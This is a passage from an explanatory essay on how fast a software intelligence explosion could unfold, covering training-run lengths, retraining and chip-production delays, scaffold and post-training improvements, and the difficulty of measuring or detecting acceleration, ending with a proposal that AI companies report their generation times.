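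Software with room for a trillionfold improvement in efficiency can double its efficiency about 40 times. At one doubling every three months, that would take ten years. If each three-month generation were instead 100 times as efficient as the last, it would take 18 months.

The three months in the software loop are spent computing rather than waiting for the outside world. The updates in a training run have to happen one after another, as AlphaZero's did. A run of a million three-second updates lasts about 35 days. Cutting each update to a tenth of a second would reduce that to about 28 hours. Adding chips can shorten each update by splitting up its work, but eventually the chips spend most of their time exchanging results.

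Today's training runs are much longer than they have to be. Epoch AI found that training time for leading models has grown by about 40 percent a year since 2020, and expects it to reach about nine months around 2027, after which longer runs stop being worthwhile. Companies choose long runs to get more out of a fixed number of chips. If progress sped up, they could choose shorter ones, since a model that takes nine months to train might be out of date before it was finished.

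But to use a gain in efficiency to shorten its training cycles, a company has to give up some of the improvement it could make in each one. If its training methods become ten times as efficient, it can train an equally good model in nine days instead of 90, or it can spend the full 90 days on a better one.

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that if the first training run takes 100 days, a software intelligence explosion takes about three times as long as it would without retraining, and more than ten months in all but very extreme cases. If the first run takes 30 days, the explosion takes about twice as long as it would without retraining. In a summary, Forethought tentatively concludes that retraining would not stop progress from accelerating. These figures come from a rough research note, but they fit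 the theorem, because training time matters less if it keeps falling.

The delays in making chips are harder to avoid. A chip has many layers, and a factory has to print and etch one layer before it can add the next. An AI could save time by designing chips that existing factories can make without adapting their machinery, but the factories would still need time to make them. Expanding production takes longer because it requires new buildings and more machines. AI and robots might speed up construction, but the first improved factory would still have to be built at roughly today's pace.

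The delay can also grow with scale. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's computing power adds about a year to the time between planning that computing power and having it. A trillion-dollar cluster of chips would then arrive around 2035, instead of around 2030 as current trends suggest.

The software loop can set its own pace unless it needs more chips, in which case it has to wait for the chip loops. Forethought describes a scenario in which software improves about a thousandfold very quickly, then its progress slows, and slower explosions driven by better or more numerous chips follow.

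### Could AI improve only what updates quickly?

An AI can make some improvements to itself without retraining from scratch. Forethought expects a company in a hurry to start with the improvements that take effect soonest and move on to slower ones as the quick ones run out. Redesigning the scaffold, the software around the model, is the quickest and takes seconds.

Ord warns that such gains would soon run out if the model itself stayed the same. Suppose an agent redesigns its scaffold once a day, and the first redesign makes it 20 percent better, the second 10 percent, the third 5 percent and so on. After a week it would be 45 percent better, and it would never get past 46 percent. Redesigning the scaffold every hour would only make it approach that limit sooner. In the theorem's terms, the gains have a finite sum.

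A new model would give the agent more room to improve its scaffold, but the pace would then depend again on how fast models can be trained. A better scaffold can still speed up an explosion indirectly, by letting AI researchers find more improvements before the next training run begins. The next model would then be better, even though it would arrive no sooner.

Post-training, the further training after pretraining, is a more promising way around the delay. It can improve a model more than a scaffold can because it changes the model's weights, and it usually takes much less time than pretraining. It led to large gains in mathematics for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, but Cursor's five-hour loop produced only small gains, and Composer's larger gains came from new versions of the model. Chan and colleagues list repeated post-training as a possible way around long training runs, but consider it unclear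 how far it can go.

An AI could also combine fast and slow loops, post-training its current model every few days while it trains the next one. Growth would then be fairly smooth while the quick improvements lasted. If they ran out after a month, the remaining two months of a three-month training run would bring little progress, and the long-run growth rate would depend on how much each new model added.

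### Measuring an explosion

All of these models treat ability as a single number, but researchers don't agree on how to measure it, and the choice of scale can change the apparent shape of growth. In chess, a lead of 400 Elo points means odds of about ten to one. A program that gains 400 points a year improves steadily on that scale, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Ord shows that an asymptote is less sensitive to the choice of scale, because if a quantity reaches infinity by some date, so does its logarithm.

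Some measures can reach infinity without anything remarkable happening. If an AI's success rate on a set of tasks rises from 90 to 99 to 99.9 percent, the average number of tasks per failure goes from 10 to 100 to 1,000. At 100 percent that number is infinite, but the AI has only become perfectly reliable at those tasks. METR reports a time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete, measured by how long a person would need. Ord thinks this could also rise without limit while the AI still lacked creativity or needed far more examples than a person to learn something new.

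Solomonoff's model has a related gap because it measures computing power, and more computing power doesn't necessarily produce better ideas. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how to combine gains in efficiency and capability into one number. Cheaper AI makes it possible to run more AI researchers, but smarter ones may find things that no number of weaker ones would.

Measurements over a short period can't show whether an asymptote lies ahead, even with a perfect scale. In the table of computing speeds, the history with no minimum and the one with a three-month minimum are identical for three years and nine months, and start to differ only in the last three months before the first reaches infinity. A rising growth rate doesn't prove there is an asymptote either. If ability grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next, 30 percent the next and so on, it would grow faster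 than any exponential but stay finite at every date.

Even telling whether progress is accelerating at all takes time. Li and colleagues calculated how many improvements an observer must see to distinguish acceleration from steady growth with a 5 percent risk of error. They used the same estimates of λ and β but assumed no delay, so ability does reach infinity. If each improvement raises ability by 1 percent, the observer needs to see 130 of them, which takes 6.6 months on average and leaves about ten months before the asymptote. If each improvement doubles ability, the observer needs only nine, but seeing them takes about 17 months and leaves less than two.

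These figures are optimistic because they apply to an observer who sees every improvement as it happens and knows in advance both the starting pace and how quickly an explosion would speed up. Outsiders usually see a model only when a company releases it. Ord therefore suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A list of the steps in each cycle would also be useful, because generation time could fall from six months to three through removing human delays, which can happen only once, or through faster training, which might continue.
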